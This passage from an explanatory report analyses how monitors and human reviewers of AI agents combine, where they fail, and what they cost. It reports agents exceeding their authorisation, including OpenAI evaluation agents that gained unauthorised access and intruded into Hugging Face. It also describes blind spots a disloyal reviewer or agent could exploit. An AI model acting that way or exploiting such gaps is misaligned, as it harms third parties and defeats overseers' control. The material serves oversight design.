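False alarm rates change in the opposite direction. If the two reviewers have false alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂) when either can block an action and *f*₁ × *f*₂ when both must agree to block it. The table applies this to the company with a million actions a day, using two reviewers that each miss 10% of harmful actions and flag 1% of harmless ones.

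| Rule | Harmful actions caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Either may block | 99 | about 19,900 | 0.5% |
| Both must agree | 81 | about 100 | 45% |

The rule for combining two reviewers' verdicts also determines how much damage a disloyal reviewer can do. If both must agree to block an action, one disloyal reviewer can let everything through. If either can block it alone, the combined miss rate can't exceed that of the better reviewer, whatever the other does. An operator could therefore add the newest model as a second monitor without trusting it, and the worst outcome would be extra false alarms.

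### Shared mistakes

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the reviewers' mistakes are independent. They rarely are, because some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. The reviewer in the earlier example catches 99% of nine kinds of harm but only 9% of the tenth, so it misses 10% overall. Two such reviewers would both miss about 8.3% of all harmful actions, rather than the 1% that multiplication gives, even if their mistakes were independent within each kind of harm. Nearly all of the actions they both miss would be of the tenth kind.

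If *r* is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, the rate at which both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

If two reviewers each miss 10% of cases, both miss the same 1% when the correlation between their misses, *r*, is 0. That share rises to 2.8% when *r* is 0.2 and 5.5% when it is 0.5. When *r* is 1, the second reviewer catches nothing that the first one missed.

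Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On another with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

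Using a second reviewer from a different company helps less than one might hope. After adjusting for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two from different companies. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they had different makers and architectures. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

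One argument for keeping an older model among the reviewers is that its mistakes may overlap less with the newest model's, though it will make more of them. It may also object to good work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong.

Forecasts show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, whereas 0.1 to 0.3 is typical between human forecasters. If two reviewers each missed 10% of problems and their misses were as correlated as these models' errors, together they would still miss 7.9%, so the second reviewer would catch only about a fifth of what the first let through.

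Polling more models does not necessarily help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of legal questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. Yet at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. A rule that lets any single reviewer block an action would catch harm that only one reviewer recognizes, which a majority vote would miss. But it would also act on every reviewer's false alarms, which is hard to accept when harm is rare.

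None of these studies had models review an agent's actions. The multiple-choice results also measure something slightly different from what an operator needs to know, which is how often two reviewers are wrong about the same action. Two models can both get a legal question wrong and still disagree by choosing different wrong answers, which can't happen when two reviewers both approve a harmful action. An operator can measure these shared misses by giving both reviewers the same planted attacks and counting the ones that neither flags.

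### What people added in Anthropic's test

Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers allows this calculation for people and an automated check, because both judged the same dangerous commands. Anthropic published how many commands each caught and how many only one of them caught, so the remaining numbers can be found by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 |
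| Check allowed | 6 | 110 |

The check alone stopped 937 commands, or 89.0%. Blocking every command that either the person or the check refused would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, because people refused only 6 (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the check let through.

People and the check made slightly correlated mistakes (*r* was about 0.09). If their mistakes had been independent, people would have refused about 16 of those 116, raising the combined catch rate to only 90.5%. People added little mainly because they refused so few commands of any kind.

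Requiring both to agree before blocking a command would have stopped only 137 commands, or 13.0%. A system effectively follows this rule if the user can override every block at a prompt and clicks through prompts as the testers did.

People who carefully review flagged cases could do much better than the testers, who saw the dangerous command unmarked among routine prompts. A reviewer of flagged cases knows that something looked wrong, can read the reason for the flag, and may have five minutes instead of five seconds. Real harm is also much more common among flagged cases, about 1 in 50 in the running example with the error rates of Anthropic's two-stage check.

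Human review is therefore likely to help most when operators limit it to flagged cases. But the people in Yan's experiment did no better after a model had removed many of the harmless prompts. People who see only flagged cases also can't catch what the check misses. In the tester study, such reviewers would not have seen the 116 commands that the check allowed.

### Passing on the uncertain cases

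In a cascade, a cheap reviewer decides the clear cases and passes the rest to a more expensive one. Kramár and colleagues describe a version with two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, for a probe backed by a language model:

- If the probe's score is τ₁ or lower, the system allows the input.
- If the score lies between τ₁ and τ₂, the language model decides.
- If the score is τ₂ or higher, the system blocks the input.

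For example, with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.95, the probe that scored "copy the passwords" at 0.73 would pass it to the language model.

A cascade misses the harmful actions that the probe clears, plus those that the model wrongly clears. Suppose that 4 of 100 harmful actions score below τ₁, 30 fall between the thresholds and 66 score above τ₂. If the model misses 10% of the 30 it receives, the cascade misses 4 + 3 = 7 of the 100. If 5% of harmless actions fall between the thresholds, the model reads about 50,000 of the day's million actions.

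The operator chooses the thresholds using labelled examples. Lowering τ₁ sends more cases to the model, which costs more, but fewer harmful cases get through on the probe's verdict alone. The two thresholds don't have to be equally far from the score at which the probe would flag a case by itself. Kramár and colleagues found that spacing them equally was simple but not the best choice.

On cyberattack requests to Gemini, their cascade had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when the probe passed about 8% of cases to Flash. They also report that a cascade beat Flash at roughly one fiftieth of its cost. The two results may come from different thresholds, because sending Flash 8% of equally long inputs would cost about one twelfth as much as sending it all of them.

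A cascade can beat the stronger reviewer in it if the probe is more reliable than the model at very high and very low scores. Beyond a certain point, passing more cases to the model made the results worse. As the second reviewer, Flash did better than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost. But the uncertainty was large enough that most of these rankings could change, and the test covered users' requests, not agents' actions.

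The rule also relies on the first reviewer being uncertain when it is wrong. If a classifier gives a harmful action a score of 0.01, the action never reaches the model. Language models can be confidently wrong too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested four models on 46 difficult science questions and found that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each usually repeated it when asked again. The sample was small, with only six questions that all four models got wrong, but the finding is a reason for operators to also send the second reviewer a few randomly chosen cases that the first reviewer considered clear.

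The first reviewer in the cascade can also let any action through by giving it a low suspicion score. If that reviewer were disloyal, it could hide actions from the trusted model or person further along. Operators therefore need stronger grounds for trusting the first reviewer than any later one. A linear probe suits this position because it can't plan against the operators, although it may still miss a lot.

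### Anthropic's two-stage check

Anthropic's check is a cascade without an upper threshold. The fast stage either allows an action or flags it for the slower stage, and the check blocks an action only if both stages flag it. As the formula for agreement predicts, adding the slower stage reduced false alarms but increased misses. False alarms fell from 8.5% to 0.4%, while misses rose from 6.6% to 17% on the 52 real cases and, as Anthropic reports, from 1.8% to 5.7% on the synthetic attempts to send data out.

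The slower stage cleared about 95% of the harmless actions it received and about 11% of the harmful ones. Both stages run on the same model and read the same text, except for the last instruction, which asks for an immediate yes or no in the fast stage and careful reasoning in the slow one. The second stage is a more careful reading by the same reviewer, not an independent opinion. It also takes fairly little extra computation, because the system can reuse nearly all of its processing of the text.

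In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The user could easily settle many of these cases, because they know what they meant. After a block, the agent may ask the user for permission, and repeated blocks return the session to manual approval, or end it if no user is present. But when the check mistakes a vague request for consent, it doesn't block the action, so nothing prompts the agent to ask.

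### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher miss rate for the same product. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user authorised (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The researchers wrote 128 requests for four kinds of routine work, such as cleaning up branches or restarting a service. The user's aim was always clear, but the requests could leave open which items the agent was allowed to touch, how many, or how risky the change was.

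The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 overreaching actions (81%) and blocked the other 27.

Some of the 115 never reached the check, because auto mode lets agents edit files inside a project without it. These edits made up 36.8% of the 253 actions, and the published rates imply that they made up 51 of the 142 overreaching ones. Agents often resorted to them when the usual command-line tool was unavailable.

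Sending those edits to the check would still have left the miss rate far above 17%. The check read the other 91 overreaching actions and allowed 64 of them (70.3%). It also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it read, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's own traffic.

Most of the difference therefore comes from the cases tested. Anthropic collected its 52 from real sessions in which the problem had already been noticed, either by an employee who refused the action or in a later review. Ji and colleagues deliberately tested unclear authorisation, where Anthropic's check makes most of its mistakes. They say their result reflects a different workload and does not contradict Anthropic's.

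The 81% figure is too pessimistic for ordinary coding, where far fewer than half of an agent's actions overreach. It better reflects what happens when someone gives an agent a vague instruction on shared infrastructure, though Anthropic has strengthened the check since the April 2026 test. The labels are also open to question because a Claude model judged which actions overreached, and people then verified its judgements.

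The check caught bulk operations more often than single-item ones. According to Machine Heart, it missed 94.4% of overreaching actions when the request concerned a single item and 77.6% when it covered the widest range of items. It is therefore more likely to miss an agent that deletes one of a colleague's branches than one that deletes fifty.

A second reviewer with the same information might well repeat the first reviewer's mistakes, so different information may be more useful than another opinion. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) illustrates this with two commands that auto mode allowed. The user had requested exactly these commands, but each ran a program with an additional effect. One program was a deployment tool that also replaced a source file with a comment, and the other updated a database but also deleted three tables.

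The paper's own system gives the reviewer a short report of a command's effects. In the database case, the report showed the file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewer blocked the command without having to read the program. The median report was under one kilobyte, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the full record of what the program did. Approval took about three seconds. The reason for the block also helped the agent finish the job safely, which it did by backing up the database and running only the update.

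### From an alert to a person

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents is a chain that ends with people, who review the more serious alerts. In March 2026 the company said that its main monitor covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The monitor reads records of actions that have already run. A harmful action leads to a response only if the monitor receives it and flags it, any later filter keeps the flag, and a person then recognises the harm. The share that gets through the whole chain is

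coverage × share flagged × share kept × share recognised

where each share counts only the cases that passed the previous step.

Suppose coverage is 99.9%, the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions, a filter keeps 80% of those flags, and people recognise 80% of the harmful cases they see. The chain then catches about 58% of harmful actions. A company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of test attacks, and readers might mistake that for the whole system's catch rate.

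GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes this objection to what Anthropic and OpenAI have published. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how many of those attacks pass through the later filters and reach a person. GovAI also gives little weight to the agreement between OpenAI's monitor and employees' own reports, since employees may notice only the obvious cases. It concludes that outsiders can't assess how effective either company's monitoring is overall.

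It recommends that companies publish:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

Anyone could calculate the whole chain's catch rate from the first three figures. GovAI also asks companies to make their synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because otherwise the second and third figures would provide little evidence about a misaligned agent.

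Separate coverage figures for each type of deployment matter because harm may not be spread evenly across them. OpenAI's unmonitored 0.1% came mainly from custom and local setups. In the running example, 0.1% would be 1,000 actions a day, which is enough for an agent to do harm if it knows nobody is watching there. Publishing the exact gaps could help such an agent find them, so a company could give the detailed figures to an outside auditor and publish only the overall result.

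### What OpenAI noticed before and after the Hugging Face intrusion

A chain can also fail after an alert reaches the right people. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier warnings.

Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent accessing the internet without permission and using a message board that agents had improvised on a server meant to supply them with software packages. The table lists the later points at which OpenAI noticed something.

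| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What its staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reported scanning inside the research network, and responders traced it to an evaluation that was using the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of the package server, and responders found that it was under unauthorised administrator control | They took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and restricted access; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
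| 19 July | Suspicious internal activity | They began an investigation |
| 20 July | A probable link to the Hugging Face intrusion | They informed Hugging Face and began containment |

The June and July alerts were about earlier activity, so stopping the evaluation in June might not have prevented the intrusion. But the tool had raised a correct alarm, and people had traced it to the right evaluation, then decided to let the evaluation continue. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know how significant the message board was. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

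The intrusion itself was detected six days after it ended and three days after Hugging Face had made it public. The automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products was not running on these agents, so the incident does not show how well that review works.

The security news site CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and automatically pause the work if the problem isn't resolved. An evaluation like the one in June, which kept running unless somebody decided to stop it, would now pause if staff were slow or unsure. The new rule wouldn't help if staff looked at an alert and wrongly closed it.

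### The running example through a full cascade

Suppose the company with a million actions a day uses a check with the same error rates as Anthropic's two stages, so it misses 17% of harmful actions and flags 0.4% of harmless ones. Each flagged action waits until a person has reviewed it. Reviewers spend five minutes on each case and recognise 80% of the harmful ones.

The check catches 83 of the 100 harmful actions and raises about 4,000 false alarms. Reviewing the false alarms takes 333 hours a day, or about 42 reviewers on eight-hour shifts, and costs $20,000 at $60 an hour. Reviewing the 83 harmful actions adds about seven hours. The reviewers stop about 66 of them. Of the 34 harmful actions that get through, the check misses 17 and the reviewers release the other 17.

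The result depends heavily on the assumed 80%. That figure may be slightly optimistic, because only 2% of the flagged actions are harmful, and people in the baggage-screening experiment missed 30% of targets when 1% of images contained one.

| Share of harmful cases that reviewers recognise | Harmful actions stopped, of 100 |
|---|---|
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's tester study | 11 |
| 50% | 42 |
| 80% | 66 |
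| 95% | 79 |

Even perfect reviewers couldn't stop more than 83. Blocking everything the check flagged would also stop 83 and save the $20,000, but it would block the 4,000 harmless actions too. Reviewers would release most of these. If they wrongly refused 6%, about the rate at which Yan's participants refused necessary actions, 240 would remain blocked.

The company could catch more harmful actions by sending people everything the fast stage flags. They would then see 93 harmful actions and stop about 75, roughly eight more than before. But they would also have to review 85,000 false alarms, which would take about 885 reviewers. The extra work would cost about $405,000 a day, or roughly $50,000 for each additional harmful action stopped. That might be worth paying for actions that could destroy the company, but not for every action an agent takes.

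Companies that build their own cascades can easily underestimate this work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes a prototype at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. A small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person over the chat service Slack. This may be manageable for one engineer, but at a million actions a day, the other 10% would be 100,000 reviews. At 30 seconds each, they would occupy about 104 people. The engineer who built the prototype dropped it when auto mode became available.

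A probe placed before the check could reduce the number of alarms. Suppose it sends the check 95% of harmful actions and 10% of harmless ones, and that its mistakes are independent of the check's. The check then flags 79 harmful actions, of which people stop 63. False alarms fall from 4,000 to 400, which four or five reviewers could handle. But if the probe sends on every harmless action that the check would flag, all 4,000 false alarms remain, and people stop three fewer harmful actions than they would without the probe. The company should therefore measure how much the false alarms overlap before it hires fewer reviewers.

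Returning refusals to the agent, as Anthropic does, avoids much of the human work. After a false alarm, the agent usually finds another way, though it may ask the user for permission instead. But a single refusal may be the only sign that an agent tried to steal data. If the agent then goes back to its normal work, nobody investigates, and it can try again the next day. This is another reason to alert a person after a single refusal when the suspected harm is serious.
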